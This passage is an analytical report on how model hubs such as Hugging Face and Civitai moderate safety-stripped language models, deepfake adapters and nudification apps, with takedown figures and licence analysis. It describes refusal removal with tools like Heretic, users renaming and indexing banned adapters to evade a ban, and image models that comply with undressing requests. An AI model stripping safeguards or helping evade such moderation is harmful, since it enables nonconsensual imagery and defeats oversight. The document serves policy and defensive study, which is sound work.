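The milder measures work better against some harms than others. Removing a general uncensored model from the rankings keeps it from people who would only have found it by chance. The same step does almost nothing about an adapter made to depict someone's former girlfriend, because the person who wants it probably has the link.

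GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, bans projects that are designed for, or "suggest in any way", the use of AI tools to make child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Its moderators look at how the developers configured and marketed the project, what the documentation contains, where it links, and what help the maintainers give. This rule handles adapters better than Hugging Face's does because it covers tools.

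Civitai, a hub for image models, chose a rule based on what a model depicts. Under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of real people, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all 35,000 models its researchers had analysed for *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of the two hubs. A moderator applying Civitai's rule only has to decide whether a model depicts an identifiable person, but the rule also removes harmless likenesses, including those of people who agreed.

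Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, has long included models labelled "uncensored" in its own library. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, operates under Chinese rules on online content, which also restrict political material.

### Why ordinary moderation fits models badly

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who study how platforms govern what users post, regard models as one of the hardest moderation problems so far. An AI system can contain content, and it is also an open-ended tool. For example, an image adapter can store enough about a woman's face to reproduce it, while the pictures it produces depend on what each user types.

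A moderator can judge a photograph against a rule by looking at it, and everyone who later opens the file sees the same image. To judge a model, the moderator has to run it, choose prompts, and guess what thousands of other people will ask for. Software that recognises known abusive images does not help much, because an image generator makes new ones.

Rules about content don't cover adapters, because an adapter file contains no images. Rules about tools can cover too much, since almost any capable model can be used to do something terrible. For example, a ban on every model that could produce a nude image would remove most general image generators.

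Gorwa and Veale describe four practices that the industry has developed in response, which they consider important but limited: licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and open discussion of policy. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face wrote that the risks of AI systems need deeper analysis than those of static content, and it made consent a core value. It added in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that models get harder to moderate as they become able to produce more kinds of output, and it listed three things it considers: where an upload came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it.

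### Three tests for removal

A hub can base its decision on any of three questions.

- Stated purpose: does the uploader present the model as a means to something the hub forbids?
- Measured capability: when a tester runs the model, does it do the harmful thing?
- Likely use: given its subject, its base model, where people link to it and who downloads it, what will most users do with it?

They give different answers for the same uploads.

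| Upload | Stated purpose | Measured capability | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter of a named actress for a pornographic image generator | Remove only if the page mentions sexual images | Remove, but the test itself causes harm | Remove |
| General chat model without safety training | Keep | Remove, along with many ordinary models | Keep, perhaps with a label |
| Model advertised for offensive hacking | Remove, unless the purpose is authorised testing | Depends on how skilled it is | Unclear |
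| Merge with an undisclosed safety-stripped parent | Keep | Remove or relabel | Unclear, since users do not know what it is |

Likely use is enough to decide the case of the actress's adapter, and a moderator can judge it without generating anything sexual. The adapter reproduces her face, and its settings file names a base model that people use for pornography. Stated purpose is less reliable because the uploader can delete the incriminating sentence. Measuring capability is worse, since a moderator would have to make sexual pictures of a real woman to prove that the adapter can produce them. An actress could in principle have licensed her likeness, so the hub can give the uploader a chance to prove consent and should disable the file in the meantime.

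The chat model is a harder case. Its maker advertises the removal of refusals, which is not a forbidden purpose. A compliance test would flag it, but also models that never had safety training, such as Mistral's original model. Much of the visible use is lawful, so a warning label and a lower ranking seem proportionate for most such models. Removal is easier to justify when a model is capable enough to give serious help with, say, a biological weapon.

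For the hacking model, a hub should read the wording carefully, because professional testers also call their work "offensive security." It should distinguish a page that offers to test systems with the owner's permission, which is lawful, from one that boasts of working ransomware. A model's title may not show how useful it would be to a criminal, since a weak model can have a lurid title and a strong one a bland title. In tests by Fasano and colleagues that Stokel-Walker cites, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. That skill comes from the original model. Removing its safeguards mainly makes the model more likely to use the skill for anyone who asks.

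Only a capability test would catch the merge, because its page doesn't mention any problem. But removing it immediately would be harsh, since the person who made it may not have known about the parent. The hub could ask the uploader to name the parent models and leave the merge out of its rankings until they do. If the uploader refuses or lies, the hub should disable the model.

No single test is good enough for all four. Stated purpose is easy to check and explain, so it is a sensible basis for quick removals. Hubs should decide cases with an identifiable victim by likely use. Capability tests take more work and are best for correcting labels and for assessing the few models that could contribute to mass harm.

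### The cyber models of autumn 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised that its refusals had been removed for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several other models on the site in November. One was another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, but its title didn't mention offensive cyber work. Users could download it after accepting conditions, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

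The decision does not look like a strict stated-purpose test, in which the advertisement matters and the weights do not, because Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that openly advertised offensive hacking. The page for one described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. On its face, that page breaks the ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code.

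Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have acted on a complaint about that one, or it may have accepted gating as a sufficient safeguard for some of the rest. Without an explanation, uploaders who want to comply cannot tell whether the problem was the model's title, its capability or its lack of gating. Anyone trying to evade the rule has good reason to try changing the title first.

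A similar, earlier case involved image models. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on models designed to make sexual images of celebrities, some of them teenagers. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models in the article after the reporters sent it links to them.

### The AI Forensics study of image tools

Hugging Face also runs applications called "Spaces", which are web pages where a visitor can use a model without installing anything. In *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics examined whether people could use Spaces to undress someone in a photograph.

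In the first of the study's three parts, Bouchaud collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on June 25, 2026, up to 100 for each. He then had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. The sample came to nearly 500 Spaces. The code of 3% showed some check on the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

He then gave the models behind the nine most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a six-word request to make the person topless. He used no tricks and did not rephrase the request. Seven of the models complied. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

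AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In one week they received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. About 790 (73%) were sexual. Of these, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests targeted famous people.

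The 73% is not necessarily a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. People whom mainstream chatbots refuse have to look elsewhere, while people with an innocent photo to edit do not, so an obscure Space probably attracts more than its share of sexual requests. Someone who gets an error may also reword the request and be counted twice. A language model classified the requests, with people checking a subset, and nobody knows how many of the photographs showed real people. None of this affects the result for the seven models, which anyone can repeat. Even if the true share of sexual requests were half as high, it would still be a serious problem for a hub that prohibits sexual content made without consent.

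Two days after the study came out, US Senator Margaret Hassan sent a letter citing a WIRED report on Hugging Face's reply (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). WIRED reported that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image tools had adopted and was working on it. The company had also argued that filtering every request or scanning every output across the platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had ever tried.

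AI Forensics answered with a prototype a week later. As Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain, finding nudity in the output is not enough, because people also make sexual images of imaginary or consenting people. The detector has to establish that the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the result. It does so in four steps:

1. send a test photograph to the Space with a request to undress the person;
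2. measure how similar the faces in the original and the result are;
3. check the result for sexual content;
4. flag the Space if the faces match and the content is sexual.

Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other software send them requests, so a hub could test most of them automatically. AI Forensics ran automated tests in August and found several Spaces that could edit images to undress any person.

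Hugging Face's argument was about monitoring every request as it arrives, whereas the prototype tests each application periodically, so the prototype does not refute it. Periodic testing takes far fewer resources, and it would have been enough to find the tools in the study. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, and they admit that their threshold for a matching face is arbitrary. Their method also misses pictures that sexualise someone who stays dressed, and celebrity fakes for which the user supplies no photograph. A dishonest developer could change a Space after it passes, so the hub would have to retest it whenever the code changes.

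### Hosted applications and downloadable weights

A Space and a file of weights call for different standards, even when both use the same model. When Hugging Face runs a Space on its own computers, it can test the Space, require a filter, watch for abuse and switch it off at once. When someone downloads the weights, the company sees the download but nothing afterwards. It may reasonably have a greater duty to the people in the photographs when its own computers generate the pictures.

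A moderator can close an application without removing its model. Many of the models in the study also remove backgrounds and restore old photographs, so deleting them would hurt far more people than it protected. Requiring popular image-editing Spaces to check their output would affect far fewer lawful users, and some Spaces already use a ready-made function to block explicit images. But an adapter that reproduces one woman's face for a pornographic generator has no comparable range of innocent uses, so the hub has to restrict or remove the weights themselves.

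### Objections to stricter moderation

Some developers object that removing refusals does not give a model a criminal purpose. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into an "answering machine" and nothing more. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish the technique, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the results. These doubts are a good reason not to ban all models without refusals, but they do not justify hosting a model advertised for ransomware or an adapter sold to reproduce a stranger's face.

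Another objection is that restrictions could block lawful sexual material. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not argue against pornography; they criticize only images of real people who did not consent. A hub that relied only on a nudity filter would ignore that distinction and penalize artists and consenting adults. Checking for a real person's likeness takes more work but targets the actual harm.

The most serious worry about strict central moderation is that it would give the hub too much power. Hugging Face's newsletter argues that open development spreads power over AI among many people, though it concedes that this leaves less control over risk. A strict moderator would take back some of that power. It would also make mistakes with wide effects, because a company can lose access to its models and data sets when its account is suspended, as ConductAtlas points out. These concerns do not justify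 leaving up a tool that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls, but they support using reversible measures and giving uploaders reasons they can contest.

Moderation also takes staff time. At about 2,500 new models a day, spending one minute on each would occupy five people full-time, not counting work on Spaces and appeals. Reviewers therefore have to concentrate on reported uploads, popular ones and categories where one download can hurt someone.

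### Reports, reasons and appeals

Anyone can report a repository to Hugging Face, which opens a public discussion on the repository, according to the company's *Moderation* page. This suits a dispute about a mislabelled model, since other users can add evidence and see the outcome. It works badly for a woman who finds an adapter of herself, because to report it she has to say publicly what the file does and whom it depicts. The page describes no private way to report a repository, although copyright holders have a dedicated email address. In a letter, Hassan asked how someone in the woman's position is supposed to notify the company.

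Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain by email, and the company promises in its policy to review complaints diligently. ConductAtlas notes that the company sets no deadline for resolving a complaint and no notice period before a suspension. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets users go to a certified out-of-court body.

There is little public information about enforcement. Hassan had to ask Hugging Face how many Spaces could generate nonconsensual sexual images and how many it had removed, with answers due by August 20. The profile page for the company's staff moderators does not give the size of the team.

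A hub could fix much of this with a public log of its decisions. Each entry would need the file's hash, the rule it broke, the measure taken, the date and the result of any appeal. For abusive models, the hub could leave out the title and the name of the person depicted. With this log, outsiders could have compared the cyber model that Hugging Face removed with those it kept, and other hubs could have recognised the same file.

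### If Nvidia takes over

Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. On December 4, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

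A richer owner could pay for more moderators and testing. Huang wrote in the announcement that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. But his specific promises, such as not requiring anyone to use Nvidia's chips, are about openness. He made no commitment about which uploads the hub would remove or how it would explain its decisions.

The sale would also make unexplained removals harder to trust. If the hub disabled a derivative of a model that competes with Nvidia's, that model's developer could suspect a commercial motive. A right to remove anything at the company's sole discretion would strengthen that suspicion. Moderators could answer it by applying published criteria and giving reasons for each removal.

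## Making a removal effective when copies spread

Disabling a model on a hub stops downloads from one page. Anyone who already has the file can upload it again under another name, on the same hub or a different one. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded thousands of adapters this way, and a year later Hugging Face still hosted adapters of the same kind.

### The Civitai ban and the migration

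Civitai had many such models to ban. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were adapters tailored to a real person's likeness. Civitai also ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 15 million downloads of deepfake models since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models, and some of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

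Civitai's users paid for images with "Buzz", a site currency that cost a dollar per thousand, and could offer it as a bounty to anyone who would make what they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* and confirmed that 323 asked for deepfakes of real people. Some requests were for explicit deepfakes, which Civitai's rules already prohibited. LoRAs featured in 86% of the deepfake requests, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

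Payment companies had leverage over Civitai because people bought Buzz by card. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find. This did not satisfy the processor, and card payments were to stop on May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and it also cited new laws in the US and Europe. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of fake pornography "at least temporarily".

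Users had started copying the models earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. Hundreds of them organised the work on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. They also built a website that indexes the copies. Visitors can enter a model's old name, old address or hash to get sample pictures and a link to the copy.

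404 Media found more than 5,000 of the copies through this index, using a list of deleted models and their hashes from Wagner and Cetinic. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so about a tenth had visibly reappeared on Hugging Face. The share that survived somewhere is probably higher, because people also keep copies on other sites and on their own computers.

Hugging Face removed only some of the models that Transformer reported to it in July 2025. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the archive project in their profile, and it continued to host other adapters from the same accounts. A spokeswoman said that people could report such models on the site or privately by email. One of the models, which made sexual images of a teenage-looking actress, had been online for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban, and not everything the reporters found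 was a result of the migration.

By June 2026 Hugging Face had removed that model and some or all of the content from the other accounts in the investigation, but most of the accounts still existed. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that another user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. Their filenames included the name of the pornographic image generator they were made for, so a moderator could have found them with a text search.

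The AI Forensics study followed in July. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, then referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. Removal was also incomplete on Civitai, where old deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available in February 2026, according to Biometric Update.

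### Payment companies as regulators

Payment companies got Civitai to make changes within weeks that repeated press reports about fake pornography had not brought about. Many Civitai users moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art, but in July 2025 it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* called the processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online.

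Nobody elected payment processors to regulate models, and their rules have been inconsistent. 404 Media reported in *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* that Stripe, a large processor, refused customers in the lawful adult industry while handling payments for sites that produced fake pornography of real people. Processors' rules can also affect material with no victim. In *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*, 404 Media reported that Fansly, a subscription site, effectively banned furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and blamed processors for classing some furry art as simulated bestiality.

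Civitai's ban was also somewhat blunt. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might have wanted for satire. A creator who objects can complain to the hub, but the hub cannot change a condition set by its payment company. The decision happened to favour the women depicted, but they had no formal part in it.

Pressure from payment companies also works only on sites that need card payments from the people who use the models. A hub that earns its money from businesses is harder to influence this way, and an archive run by volunteers may take no payments at all. Payment companies are poor at writing rules, but they are useful for enforcing them against sites that profit from breaking them.

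### How many copies a stripped model has

The migration from Civitai was a deliberate effort to save models from removal. Copies of safety-stripped language models spread even without such an effort, because redistributors routinely convert popular models into repacks. The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026.

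The team searched the hub for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through every repository of 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

| What GPT-5 classified them as | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Repacks of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Data sets for removing safety training | 178 |
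| Total | 12,360 |

No one checked a sample of the classifications by hand, and the team did not measure the classifier's error rate. The team also counted repositories, so two uploads of identical weights count twice. The broad pattern is still credible because Lin and colleagues used a different method and found an even larger share of repacks, about three quarters.

Producing an original became much easier in November 2025, when Weidmann released Heretic, which reduces the work to a single command. Before then, it took some knowledge of a model's internals. Uploads of originals rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

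Heretic may account for only part of the increase. It made 54% of the originals uploaded in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 are well above the old rate of 89, so either people were also using other methods more or some Heretic users did not mention the tool. About a fifth of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made.

Producing original models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities, and only 24% of producers also publish repacks. Repackaging is also far more concentrated than production. While 61% of producers uploaded just one model, the account mradermacher published 2,905 of the repacks (36%), Triangle104 published 936 (11%) and a third account published 364 (4%). Mradermacher takes conversion requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with requesters. 10a Labs saw no sign that the redistributors coordinate with the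 producers whose models they convert.

The team also looked for software that uses these models. It identified 1,643 applications among 44,705 candidates on GitHub. Of these applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. The team classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, whereas Lin and colleagues judged only 14 of 229 such programs (6%) malicious. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since 10a Labs counted hacking tools and anything else built to exploit the absence of safeguards as malicious. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, so the count of applications is probably too low, especially for those in Chinese and Japanese.

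### The arithmetic of a takedown

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 repacks, so a hub that removes an original leaves an average of about 2.4 working copies on its own site. The models that people most want are the hardest to remove because they have more copies. One producer, huihui-ai, uploaded 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 repacks of them, or 9.4 per original. Everyone else's originals had about 1.9 each.

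The table compares four actions, counting only originals and repacks and assuming that nobody uploads anything again.

| Action | Accounts affected | Files removed | Originals left | Repacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every original | At least 1,055 | 3,471 | 0 | 8,164 |
| Remove Triangle104's repacks | 1 | 936 | 3,471 | 7,228 |
| Remove the three largest redistributors' repacks | 3 | 4,205 | 3,471 | 3,959 |
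| Remove every original and those 4,205 repacks | At least 1,055 | 7,676 | 0 | 3,959 |

Acting against three accounts would remove more files than acting against a thousand producers. But 64% of the files would remain, including every original, and anyone could reconvert the originals with free software. Even the most drastic action in the table leaves more than one repack for each original. The figures don't show how many different models would lose all their repacks, because several accounts may have converted the same model.

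Something like the second row has happened. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, Triangle104's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. The study says that the models "continue to persist as downstream copies", but it does not report how many copies there are or why the account disappeared. The claim is plausible because other people's originals stayed in place and mradermacher takes requests. Someone could test it by checking which parent models of the 936 repacks still have a version that runs on an ordinary computer.

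New uploads also make up for removals. At 338 uploads a month, producers would match the entire stock of 3,471 originals in a little over ten months. Some people make copies before any removal. According to a December 2026 post on a Korean developers' forum, members of one file-sharing archive had stored 33 open models, 23 of them safety-stripped, while identical files were still on Hugging Face.

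### Comparing the remedies

To make a removal last, a hub has to recognise the copies. Searching for suspicious names is a poor way to do this. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words associated with abusive models, such as "teen" and "petite", and got more than 26,000 results. They warn, however, that such a word in a name is not clear evidence of abuse. The search would also have missed the archived adapters called "LORA". The table compares five other remedies.

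| Remedy | Cost to the hub | What gets past it | Risk of wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching files by hash | Almost none | Any altered or converted copy | Very low, if the original removal was right |
| Matching by lineage | About two minutes of computing per model, plus review | Distilled models and most standalone adapters | High without a test of behaviour |
| Suspending redistributors | Little | New accounts and other hubs | High, because most also host lawful models |
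| Sharing removal lists | Little computing, but hubs must agree on terms | Hubs that do not take part | One hub's mistakes spread to the others |
| Checking and gating at upload | Delay for uploaders, and staff for disputes | Unlisted files, and anyone who passes the gate and reposts | Low, though lawful uploads may wait |

Hash matching would have worked well against the Civitai migration, because the archivists renamed their files but left the contents unchanged, and their index relied on the old hashes. The hashes of all 50,000 deleted models, at 32 bytes each, would fit in 1.6 megabytes, and Hugging Face could have compared every upload with them automatically.

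Hash matching fails as soon as someone alters the file, even if the altered adapter still draws the same face. Repacking an adapter changes nearly all the numbers in its file, so the original's hash matches none of the repacked copies. Listing the hash of each known copy helps only until someone makes a slightly different one.

Comparing weights can catch repackaged copies that hashes miss. But a safety-stripped model is often almost identical to the lawful model it came from. A compressed copy of the lawful model could match the removed weights nearly as closely as a compressed copy of the stripped one, and a hub that deleted every close match would delete both. So someone has to test whether the suspected copy still refuses harmful requests.

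It takes less work to start with what redistributors declare. 10a Labs identified the base model for all but 6.3% of its entries, so the metadata of these uploads is better than the hub's average. When a hub removes an original, it could list the repacks that name it as their parent and review those first. The workload would be manageable, since uploads of uncensored models peaked at around 1,000 a month in early 2026, or about 35 a day.

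Suspending a redistributor's account is quick but often unfair. The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were among the uncensored models in the study. Suspending it would take down about 70 other models for each uncensored one. Hugging Face could instead ask the big redistributors to check a removal list before they convert anything. This would add little work because their process is already partly automated. Hugging Face could then reserve suspension for accounts that ignore the list.

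Hash matching would be more useful if hubs shared their lists. Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet was in effect such a list, and a reporter used it to find thousands of copies that Hugging Face had not removed. But hubs have different rules. Civitai deleted harmless likenesses along with sexual ones, so Hugging Face would be wrong to delete everything on Civitai's list. Each entry should state the reason for removal, and the receiving hub should make its own decision and hear its own appeals.

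The list of hashes also needs protection, because anyone who enters a hash in the archivists' index gets a link to the file. Publishing the hashes of abusive adapters would therefore help people find them. A hub should share the hashes of adapters of real people only with other hubs and with researchers who need them, but it can publish the hashes of other removed files in its log.

Unlike the other remedies, checking files before they go public can catch a file before anyone copies it. A hub could hold each upload briefly to compare hashes, and ask for more information about an adapter that names a pornographic base model. Gating downloads is weaker because the uploader normally sets the conditions, as with the safety-stripped GLM-5.3 model that Stokel-Walker found, and anyone who accepts them can republish the file without conditions.

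Civitai's users had weeks of warning, which they used to copy the models. To prevent this, a hub that plans to ban a category should disable public downloads when it announces the rule. Uploaders could keep private access while they appeal, so a mistaken removal would be easy to reverse.

### What removal achieves when copies survive

Wagner and Cetinic observe that harmful models tend to move elsewhere after a ban instead of disappearing. Kamachee and colleagues reply to the stronger claim that moderation is therefore pointless, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They point out that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers, and that someone acting on impulse may give up if the tool takes effort to find.

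Their main evidence comes from studies of piracy. One, by Smith, found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Another found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. In both cases, determined users could still find the pirated copies. The comparison is imperfect because a frustrated pirate can buy the film, while a person looking for fake nudes of a classmate has no lawful substitute and might either give up or look harder.

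The developer of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2. Users could have trained them back in, but Kamachee and colleagues found 20 adult derivatives of version 2 on Civitai for every 100 ordinary ones, compared with 49 for version 1. Making misuse harder evidently changed which model people chose, but it may not have reduced the total number of abusive images, since version 1 was still available.

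For language models, ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models available. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama, a program for running models at home, in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, is used in 30% of the applications, and the study attributes this mainly to its place in Ollama's library, where a single command installs it. New applications also began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic led to a surge of original models on the hub. This evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that removing a model from a convenient library could reduce its use more than deleting one of its many repositories.

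The Civitai ban probably made abuse harder. Most of the deleted adapters did not turn up on Hugging Face, and those that did were not found by an ordinary search. But the ban was a small obstacle for anyone who knew about the index, and Transformer's reporters said finding the models "was not difficult". None of these studies counted the fake images people made before and after the ban, which would be the best measure of whether it worked.

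People can also replace a removed adapter by training a new one. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that this takes as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card. That is easy for someone with the equipment and some practice, but many people have neither, which is why they posted bounties. Few strangers have any reason to archive an adapter of a private person, so a prompt removal may take down the only public copy.

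## Working out which licence terms bind a derivative

An upload is subject to the licences of the models that went into it, as well as to the hub's rules. A person who publishes a merge may have to follow the licence terms of a dozen models made by other people. It is uncertain how far a court would enforce those terms, because it is not settled what legal rights developers have over model weights.

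### What a model licence rests on

A copyright owner can stop others from copying or adapting a work, and a licence lets them copy or adapt it on certain conditions. Someone who ignores the conditions infringes the copyright, even if they never signed anything. A US appeals court applied this rule to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that the rule covers only conditions tied to the copyright permission itself. A developer can enforce any other promise in the licence only as a contract.

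All this assumes that copyright covers the weights. Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not in the United States, because copyright requires a human author and training is an automated process. Even if a court found an author, it might treat the weights as a functional object, which copyright does not protect. However, developers choose the data, algorithms and settings, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether those choices amount to authorship.

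Developers could instead claim the weights as a database of their training data. That would be hard to reconcile with what they tend to argue against authors and publishers, which is that models rarely or never store copies of the works they learned from. The US copyright statute does not settle whether models store such copies, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

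It is also unclear whether an adapter published without its base model is a derivative work of that model in the legal sense, because the file contains the matrices B and A but none of the numbers in W. If copyright does not cover W, the adapter cannot be a derivative work of it. If copyright does cover W, either answer is arguable, because the adapter was trained to fit W and is useless without it but copies nothing from it.

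The nearest US precedent is probably *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), about a company that sold player-made levels for the video game Duke Nukem 3D. The level files contained none of the game's artwork, yet the court found that they probably infringed, largely because they amounted to new stories about the game's hero. A language model has no comparable story, so the case is only a loose guide to how a court would treat an adapter. This uncertainty ends once somebody merges the adapter into its base and publishes the result, because the merged file contains an altered copy of the base.

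A contract does not depend on copyright, so a developer can write one that covers adapters, or even models trained on its model's answers. But a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" on a gated page has clearly agreed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that US courts are sceptical of terms that a site merely links to. Someone who downloads a merge from an anonymous account may never have seen the base developer's terms.

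### The main licences compared

In January 2026 Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, a list of prohibited uses.

| Licence | What counts as a derivative | What a modifier must pass on | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
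| Apache 2.0 | Works based on the original, unless they remain separable from it | The licence text, existing notices and a note on changed files | Allowed |
| Llama 4 licence | No definition, but the naming rule covers any AI model made or improved with Llama or its outputs | The licence, a "Notice" file, the words "Built with Llama" and a name that begins with "Llama" | Forbidden |
| Gemma terms, for models before Gemma 4 | Modifications, works based on Gemma, and models trained to perform like it, including on its outputs | The terms, a "Notice" file, a note on changed files, and the use limits as an enforceable provision | Largely forbidden |
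| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a responsible-AI licence | Much the same as under the Gemma terms | The licence, existing notices, a note on changed files, and the use limits as an enforceable provision | No specific ban |

Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence does not define a derivative, and it requires only that copies include the copyright notice and permission text. Apache 2.0 excludes separable works from its definition of a derivative. A standalone adapter may count as separable, in which case its maker can publish it on any terms.

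Uploaders often neglect even these light duties. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. They warn that these omissions put the permission itself in doubt. A court would probably be lenient with a user who relied on the owner's label, but a redistributor who wants to comply has no notices to copy.

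The naming rule in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* covers more than copyright could, because it applies even to a model that was only trained on Llama's answers. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so anyone who deliberately strips them from a Llama 4 model breaks its terms, whatever the modified model is for. People living in the European Union and companies based there also get no licence from Meta for multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. A hobbyist in Lyon therefore has no permission to fine-tune one, but may use finished products that contain it.

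Google announced in a blog post, *Gemma 4* (April 2, 2026), that Gemma 4 was the first generation of its open models under Apache 2.0. Older generations remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*. If a user breaches those terms, Google may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, part of the older terms, bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Someone modifying a model could argue that a trained tendency to refuse is not a filter, but the same clause also bans intentionally driving the model to break the policy. Removing refusals from a Gemma 3 model therefore probably violates Google's terms, but doing the same to a Gemma 4 model does not.

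Responsible-AI licences restrict what people do with a model. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, bans uses such as giving medical advice. Someone who modifies the model may remove its safeguards, but everyone who uses the modified version must still follow these restrictions.

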